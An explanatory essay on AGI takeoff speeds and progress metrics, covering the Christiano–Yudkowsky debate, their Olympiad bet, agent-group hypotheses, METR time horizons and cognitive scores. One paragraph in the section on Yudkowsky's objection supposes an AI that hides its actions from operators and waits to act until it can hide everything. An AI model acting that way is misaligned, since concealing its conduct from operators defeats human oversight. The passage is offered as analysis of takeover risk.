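(1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1

A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling is 100%. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year doubling (41%). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year.

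Three invented growth paths show where the test draws the line. Each ends in a year when output doubles.

| Year | Gradual | Late surge | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 3% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total growth, years 2 to 5 | 123% | 63% | 13% |
| Result of the test | Slow | Fast | Fast |

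On the gradual path, the world moves within five years from normal growth to doubling its output in a single year, which still counts as slow under the test. Bostrom would have called it moderate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's argument, notes that even his gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. There is hardly any historical precedent for failing the test. When AI Impacts looked for a doubling of output that was not preceded by one taking four times as long, it pointed to the period between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, for which output figures are largely guesswork.

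Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought a slightly worse version of any powerful system would probably come first. If an incredibly intelligent AI could transform the world, he argued, the slightly worse one could transform it almost as much. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half that sum for an AI that merely changed the world radically, and earned six months of enormous profits. In his view, investors who see AGI coming will not pass up such an opportunity, so weaker systems will already have changed the world when the most powerful ones appear. Astral Codex Ten puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

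### Yudkowsky's objection

In a chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage. He accepted that an earlier, weaker system always exists, but said it may come only hours earlier and have almost none of the later system's effect. Christiano's argument depends on technology turning smoothly into ability, and ability into impact on the world. Yudkowsky thought either step could fail.

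A small change in design can produce a large change in ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used mostly familiar techniques and yet broke the trend in playing strength. Ability may also have to pass a threshold before it has any effect. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators would be caught if it did anything suspicious, so it has good reason not to act until it can hide everything. Similarly, among harmless uses, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when nearly all the delay comes from trials, approval and manufacture.

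The third possible break is self-improvement, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases k new ones on average, the number after n generations is k^n times the number at the start. After 10,000 generations, about 0.005% of the neutrons remain if k is 0.999, while the number grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. A tiny difference in the reactor's design can therefore decide whether the reaction dies out or grows. If AI systems that improve AI have a similar threshold, we could not tell from a system just below it what a system just above it can do.

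This comparison leaves out the length of a generation. At k = 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That can be seconds in a reactor, but it would be 58 years if each generation were a new AI model that took a month to build. Crossing the threshold leads to a sudden jump only if generations are short or the system passes the threshold by a wide margin.

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone, with no boom first. His prediction of ordinary growth rests mostly on a claim about institutions. He wrote that flawless machine translation would not remove the barriers to trade, migration and hiring abroad that are unrelated to language. Governments could already raise output greatly by opening borders and letting people build houses, but they choose not to. He accepted that companies might earn a great deal from weaker AI in the meantime,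 but thought this would not change the outcome.

The two men also disagreed about the word "slow". Christiano pointed out that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, since its effects begin before the most powerful systems exist. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the largest effects to be further in the future.

### The historical examples

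Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of human impact on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful. Engineers will select AI systems for usefulness from the start, so they should find the useful intermediate versions that evolution missed. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. Natural selection turned an ape into a human with a fairly small number of genetic changes, and he took this to show that a small addition to some designs can make an animal far more general, whatever the selection was for.

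The example is weaker evidence about impact than it looks. People with essentially modern brains lived for a few hundred thousand years before any of them farmed. Genewein and colleagues attribute much of the later growth in human abilities to accumulated knowledge and the division of labour. They write that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt to survive. Yudkowsky answered that 10,000 years is an instant on the scale of evolution. So the example supports a sudden takeoff only if AI development corresponds to evolutionary time. If it corresponds to the time people take to build up knowledge and institutions, the same history includes a long period of preparation.

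His examples from technology have a similar pattern:

- The Wright brothers had no earlier powered aircraft that flew 80% slower. But they had flown gliders for years, and after their first powered flight in 1903 it took about a decade for anyone to run a scheduled airline.
- The first nuclear reactor crossed the threshold for a chain reaction on one afternoon in 1942. It produced about half a watt, and more than a decade passed before a nuclear power station supplied a public grid.
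- AlphaFold 2 astonished biologists by how well it predicted the shapes of proteins. The first AlphaFold had already surprised them, however, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that neither had done much to the world outside research.
- No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Bitcoin itself, though, had very few users in its first year.

In each case ability crossed a threshold quickly, as Yudkowsky says, and large effects followed over years. The atomic bomb is the exception, because its effect was immediate. The first one used in war was over a thousand times more powerful than the largest conventional bomb. It came from a secret government project that sold nothing during development, and its destructive effect didn't depend on customers or permits.

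Christiano's side has fewer specific examples to cite. He claims that technology normally progresses incrementally, and Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's essay treats this as a default without arguing for it from examples. Later AI development gives the claim some support. Companies sell each generation of language model while they train the next, and investment has risen with each generation's success, much as Christiano described. But growth in products and spending does not establish that the economic effect will grow in proportion before AGI arrives.

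### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a question on which their predictions would differ. Yudkowsky named some outcomes he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Most such questions could not be answered until it was too late to learn from them. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils that sets six hard problems a year and awards gold to roughly the top 8% of contestants.

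*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of a bet on whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano separately gave a chance of under 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem, chosen by a fixed rule and usually the sixth.

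Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility rather than money, and Christiano measured it in bits. Christiano gave a gold medal a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if it happens. If it doesn't, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first wrote that an observer who trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. He moved that advice to a footnote after a reader objected, since neither man had studied the question for long.

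AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in steps. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together reached the silver standard with 28 of 42 points, after experts had translated the problems into formal language and the systems had computed for two to three days. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini scored 35, just enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems within the contest's 4.5-hour limits, reading them and writing its proofs in ordinary language, and that the contest's coordinators marked the work. OpenAI announced the same result for an experimental model. In the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the company said the model had no tools or internet access.

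Christiano had said on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. According to a later comment under his original post, the market settled on yes and he confirmed it, which meant Yudkowsky had won. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held that year, since neither model solved the sixth problem.

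The medals were weak evidence of how good the models had become. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which run from 5 for the easiest IMO problems to 50 for the few he considers brutal. The five solved problems were rated 5 to 25, and the unsolved one 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest that spring, and DeepMind's specialised system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 result would have been far more informative if a problem of middling difficulty had replaced an easy one, whether or not the models solved it. Epoch AI did find the models' reliability new, because each model submitted one answer per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

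In 2022, Christiano expected luck to matter, because an AI would get several attempts and some years' problems suit machines. Before knowing the outcome, he also wrote that automated theorem proving was a poor guide to fields that attract heavy investment, because few people had worked on it, and that there was almost no earlier trend to compare a medal with. Still, he said that gold might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold only in some years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

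The outcome is better evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether it improves in sudden jumps. Christiano underestimated how soon AI would reach gold. But the top scores rose from 28 points (silver) in 2024 to 35 (gold) in 2025 and then to a perfect 42, which several systems achieved in 2026. That climb fits his picture of gradual progress reasonably well.

### General ability as a collection of services

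Both men assumed that the decisive event would be building a very capable system. Drexler questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He noted that companies build AI products to perform particular tasks, and increasingly use AI to build them. If every step of this work becomes automatic, the result is what he called comprehensive AI services, a set of tools that can supply any service people want, including the development of new ones.

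Suppose a shipping firm needs software to read Portuguese contracts, and none exists. One service collects sample contracts, another designs and trains a model, a third tests it, and the firm receives a finished product. No part of this system understands the whole world or has plans of its own. The services have general ability as a group because together they can produce a specialist for any task. AI can still speed up its own development, but through many separate tools rather than a single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler argued that the economy could get nearly all the benefits of advanced AI without an agent that has broad, long-term goals, though he did not deny that someone could build one.

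Drexler's forecast has partly come true. People buy AI as a service, and models learn mainly during development, before customers use them, a separation he emphasised. But he expected many specialised systems, whereas a few general models now supply most of the services. This makes the gap between a service and an AGI much smaller than he supposed. Companies also train these models to work as agents for hours at a time because customers want whole projects done.

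Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, set out a newer version of the idea, the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They suggest that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, each below the level of AGI, whose skills complement one another. An insurer might ask a coordinating agent to estimate the flood risk of a thousand buildings, a job that no agent in the group could do alone. The coordinator would pass the satellite images to one agent, the water-flow calculations to a second and the local building rules to a third, then combine the results.

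If AGI emerges from a group of agents, it may have no launch date. Nobody would have decided to build it, and safety tests of individual agents could miss what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to trade and cooperate inside controlled markets, with transaction records, reputations they can lose, and human oversight. This hypothesis is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden takeoff, since the group could improve a little at a time, or one new agent could fill the last important gap and make the whole group useful at once.

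Errors can accumulate in such groups, much as LeCun argued they do in long answers. If a job passes through ten agents and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the job comes out right only about 60% of the time, unless someone or something catches the mistakes. A patchwork of agents with the right skills may therefore stay well below general ability until its members become reliable.

### A series of changes after AGI

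Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the point where AGI already exists. In their terms, an AGI performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate together: more compute and data, new kinds of AI method, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI.

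The route through groups does not require any individual system to get smarter. A company with one human-level AI can copy it, along with everything it has learned, and the copies can exchange information much faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who talks to every employee directly, which would remove the need for most layers of management. They also point out that such labour could get cheaper quickly. If the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They call the cheap, large-scale supply of mental work "cognitive industrialization", and it would happen even if the best models stopped improving.

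From this they tentatively conclude that, if progress keeps accelerating, it may be wrong to picture one great step when human-level AI arrives. "A series of transformative societal changes", spread across many fields of science and technology, might be a better description. They do not claim to have shown that progress will keep accelerating, and they list several obstacles that could slow everything down, including the difficulty of judging work that is better than any human could do, the time that physical experiments take, and limits imposed by governments.

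The suggestion also does not settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because several successive changes could each be gradual or each be abrupt. It makes a single date for AGI less important, though, because a human-level system that is very expensive to run would have very different effects from an equally capable one that costs a few dollars.

### Growth and agent groups in 2026

World output has not begun to accelerate in the way Christiano's test requires. At the present growth rate of about 3% a year, it would double in about 25 years, and even an eight-year doubling would need growth three times as fast. A four-year doubling would need growth of about 19%. With world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, raising growth from 3% to 19% would take about $19 trillion of additional output in the first year alone. Though large for the companies, the increase in capital spending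 that the four largest American technology spenders planned for 2026 was some $315 billion, or about a quarter of one percent of world output.

Ordinary growth is not yet strong evidence against Christiano or Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected growth to remain ordinary until the end, so his view is hard to refute in advance. Christiano gave no year by which the acceleration had to start, but ordinary growth will count more against his view as AI improves. Models that can win Olympiad gold and help write much of the world's software are the kind of weaker predecessor he expected to be valuable. If their successors become much more capable while growth stays at 3%, a four-year doubling of output before AGI will look less likely. Slow adoption could explain the same growth figures even if no sudden jump is coming. Output is also an imperfect measure of what worried both men, because a company could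 lose control of a dangerous system, or a state could gain a decisive military advantage, in a year of normal growth.

Groups of agents are already in use, which gives the third picture some support. Genewein and colleagues cite, for example, a system in which agents propose and compete over ideas for reusing existing drugs. But they observe that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial. The members are usually copies of one general model with different instructions, and the gains often come from doing many things at once.

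Adding agents to a project shortens only the work that can be done in parallel. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, and 90 of those hours are tasks that can be split among agents working at the same time. With 100 agents, those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours and finishes only about nine times faster. Such a group is faster than a single agent but may not be able to do anything the single agent could not. The patchwork hypothesis requires a mixed group that succeeds at work its best member would fail at however long it tried. One way to test it is to compare a mixed group with a group of copies of its strongest member, giving both the same varied projects and the same amount of compute.

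## Levels, cognitive scores and task length

Some researchers have proposed scales that show how far an AI system has progressed, rather than a single date for AGI that puts everything before it into one period. Google DeepMind grades systems by the share of people they outperform. A team led by Dan Hendrycks adds up scores in ten areas of cognition, and the research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. A system that falls short of AGI has a position on a scale, such as level 1 or 57%, and two systems released in the same month can have different positions. The scales measure different things, so a system can advance a long way on one and hardly at all on another.

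### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems separately on performance and generality, which the term "AGI" tends to mix. Narrow systems handle one task or a defined set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper defines five levels of performance, plus a level 0 for tools without AI, such as calculators.

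| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
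| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so one that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues therefore called them "Emerging AGI".

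The levels also help sort older definitions. According to Morris and colleagues, people who said in 2023 that AGI had already arrived were describing level 1, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. Most other definitions correspond to level 2.

The grid does not specify how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on seven tasks out of ten and at the 40th on the other three. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means nine tenths. Morris and colleagues expected the right share to be very high, though below 100%, and left the number and the list of tasks to later research. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels, and that the choice of tests remains tied to a company whose products the tests would grade.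 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality because the original grid has only "narrow" and "general".

A separate scale describes how much people let a system do by itself. Its six steps run from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy practical, but people choose how much to grant, and a hospital might use a very capable system only as a consultant. Morris and colleagues thought full autonomy would probably require ability level 4 or 5. Companies now let agents work alone for hours, although there is no agreement that their models have reached level 2, so a system's autonomy is a poor guide to its ability.

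In June 2026 Genewein and colleagues, who count a system as AGI once it reaches the "Competent AGI" level, judged that existing models were superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The judgement was informal because nobody had built the benchmark that the levels require. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after GPT-6 Astra came out, compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found that Astra had not been directly evaluated on several of the abilities those tests cover, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

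### A profile for each system

A Google DeepMind team that again included Morris has since proposed a way to do the measuring. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
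- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

Evaluators would give the system private tests of each faculty, and an independent body would audit the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests with the same tools. The system's profile would show its percentile among these adults for each faculty.

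Requiring an AGI to score above the human median in all ten faculties is stricter than requiring it to match a typical person, because most people fall below the median in at least one. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median in all ten. The true share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

Burnell and colleagues have not yet published a profile of a real system; the three in their paper are invented. They say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They want to test the whole product, including its tools, because users never use the model alone, but a history test taken with a search engine no longer measures memory. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra show how much this kind of choice can change a result.

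### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further by using a numerical score to compare an AI with a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. One version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and built their ten domains from the rest.

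Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
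| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. These points reflect new kinds of input and output as well as better thinking. Neither model scored any points for avoiding invented facts, which is worth 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval.

The zero for memory storage comes from tests that people find easy. An examiner might ask for the name of someone the model met yesterday, or for the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Developers compensate by keeping long records in the text the model reads, and by adding web search for facts it recalls unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a long input is an inefficient substitute for memory and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

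### What an average conceals

A system could score a total of 57 by being mediocre at everything, or by being excellent at most things and useless at the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could even score 90 with no long-term memory storage, though it would work like a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the way of averaging instead, on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. It varies an exponent p in a general formula for averages:

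M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is a domain score as a fraction of its maximum. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. Lower values of p give the weakest domains more influence, and at p = 0.5 the result is 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain is zero.

The geometric mean reflects the idea that one missing faculty can cripple a mind, but it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0, its overall result would jump from 0 to 39%. An examiner could cause that jump by giving partial credit for a single answer. The ordinary average is too insensitive, since the same improvement would raise it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

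The weights within the domains are also open to dispute. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while knowledge of history and culture is worth four. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the marks to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect cognition but no body would score 50%.

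A deeper objection is that human tests may not measure the same thing in machines. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would need to check this. A good vocabulary suggests that a person learns easily, because people pick up words from limited experience. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so its vocabulary is much weaker evidence of how easily it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many specific abilities, but nobody has shown that their ten scores predict how an AI will perform at unfamiliar work.

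The paper's most recent scores are for GPT-5. Newer models would probably score higher in some areas, especially on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 earned only half the marks for finding hidden rules and none for adapting to unstated ones. The ARC-AGI results suggest that both abilities have improved. A higher score for memory storage would require evidence that a system retains what it learns across days and separate conversations, which the ARC-AGI games do not test.

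### From t-AGI to the time horizon

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a scale based on time in his 2023 post *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. A "t-AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given time t for each task, on most cognitive tasks. A one-minute AGI, for example, would beat people who had a minute to answer a question. Ngo argued that a one-month AGI, compared with people who had a month of working hours, would have to surpass them at writing large software applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries.

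METR turned the idea into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only five minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, because the horizon measures human working time, not the AI's. The figure also excludes run costs and waiting time.

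The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that took a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were research-engineering problems of eight hours each. One task of about an hour was to write a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task was to write a much faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies.

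METR paid skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and recorded over 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. For each task it took the geometric mean of the successful times. It then ran each model about eight times per task, scored every run as a success or failure, and fitted a logistic curve:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%.

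On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two values determine its whole curve. An 80% chance corresponds to x = ln 4 = 1.386, and ln(289/27) is 2.37, so β is 1.386/2.37, or 0.585. For a one-hour task,

x = 0.585 × ln(289/60) = 0.92, so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.92)) = 71%

The same curve gives a 43% success rate on an eight-hour task. It also implies that the model reaches 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes, though Kwa and colleagues say they lack the data to measure horizons at such high success rates. For a firm that needs reliable work, the 80% figure matters far more than the headline one.

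The gap between the two figures is also evidence about why long tasks fail. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. That roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's values of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. For Opus 4.5, a constant chance of failure would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one. The newer model could sometimes finish much longer tasks, yet it still failed fairly often on short ones. METR has revised its calculations over time, so the comparison between the two models is only approximate.

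### What the human times mean

A one-hour task takes a capable person who is new to the project an hour. When METR tested some of its own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI results matched the contractors' times. By that comparison, a model with a one-hour horizon does work that would take an experienced maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes.

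On the two sets of longer problems, METR counted 286 successes in 558 human attempts, or 51%. A model that succeeds half the time on such a task may therefore be closer to the skilled participants than "50% success" suggests. But many tasks at work go to people who already know the job, and they would presumably succeed more often.

Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. The similar rate is good evidence against a plateau within the suite, but weaker evidence about jobs that involve colleagues, customers and unclear aims, because few such jobs resemble even the messiest tasks in the suite.

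Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration.

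Measuring how long people take to complete tasks is slow and expensive, especially for long tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates these times from models' results. It places tasks on a scale of difficulty according to which models solve them, then uses tasks with known human times to convert the scale into minutes. This could extend the measure to new benchmarks, but the estimate will be wrong if a task is hard for models for reasons that don't affect people.

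### Readings in 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised suite and put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, so its estimate can vary by about an hour depending on the suite and the calculation.

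The rate of growth depends even more on the period:

| Source | Period or measure | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | METR's 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

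The January figures predate the correction. Shorter periods include fewer models, so one unusually good release can change the slope considerably. The long series includes years when developers trained models quite differently. The British institute's figure of about four months is close to estimates from Anthropic and the AI Futures Project. Forecasts that extend these trends to month-long tasks differ by years, depending on which rate they use.

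The measurements have become less informative. METR's time horizon estimates rose to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the latter to its chart in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, few of which are that long. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data, so a small change in the fitted curve can move the horizon by many hours. METR also said its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

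The suite thus reached its practical limit about 14 months after Kwa and colleagues published their paper. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. They still recommend time horizons as one of several indicators for governments to follow. They also suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, a threshold the present suite cannot detect.

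### Jagged abilities

The usual name for AI's uneven abilities, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants using it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better than consultants without it. On another problem, which required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews, those using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. The frontier between suitable and unsuitable tasks is jagged because it does not follow what people find difficult, so users cannot easily tell whether a new task suits the model.

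The scales can rank the same system very differently because AI abilities are jagged. The imagined desk worker of 2030 beats typical professionals at computer work but has no lasting memory beyond its files. It could have a time horizon of months if good notes were enough for long projects, but its cognitive score could not exceed 90. It would perform at level 2 or higher on most tasks on DeepMind's grid, but Morris and colleagues might still not call it Competent AGI, because they regard the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality.

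The published cognitive scores give mixed evidence on whether jaggedness is fading. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one, which supports the view that developers fill the gaps one after another. But the difference between the best and worst domains grew from 8 points to 10, the maximum possible. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in her 2025 essay *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that people should expect abilities to remain very uneven. Current training methods partly support her view, because reinforcement learning improves a model most where a program can check the answer. Many jobs also depend on information that a firm has never written down. A model that learned continually could acquire some of it, which would remove one major cause of unevenness, though some tasks would still be harder to train than others.

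An AI can remain jagged and still become AGI, provided that its weakest abilities reach the human level. Its strongest abilities will probably be far beyond that level by then, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises governments to watch three specific abilities: advanced cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could acquire any of these while it still fails at something most adults do easily, so a government that waited for an overall score of 100 would act too late.

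## Two scenarios written year by year

Levels, cognitive scores and time horizons measure what AI systems can do, but not how companies, governments and the public respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked at OpenAI until 2024, has tried to describe both in year-by-year stories about the future. *What 2026 looks like*, which he published in August 2021, covers 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* (April 2025), which he wrote with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, starts in mid-2025 and reaches superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Few accounts of the years before AGI are as detailed, and by late 2026 readers could check nearly all of the first and about half of the second against events.

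### The 2021 scenario

More than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of 2022, assumed it was true, asked what would follow in 2023, and continued year by year. He hoped this method would keep him from starting with a chosen ending, as most stories do. He expected events to diverge from his story quickly.

In the story, companies turn language models into chatbots, and public excitement grows until 2023 and fades in 2024. Engineers then combine models into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". In these, one run of a model leaves notes for the next or one copy checks another's work, much as in today's agents. By 2026 these systems have become useful assistants.

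| Year | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue from the largest models repays their training cost within about a year | OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year, against training costs upwards of $100 million | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Large models of that year, such as xAI's Grok-2, used around 3 × 10^25 | Right |
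| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Most new factories opened late or could not make advanced AI chips, and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into ideological territories with separate software | No such split occurred; outsiders cannot measure hidden influence | Wrong on the split, unclear on influence |
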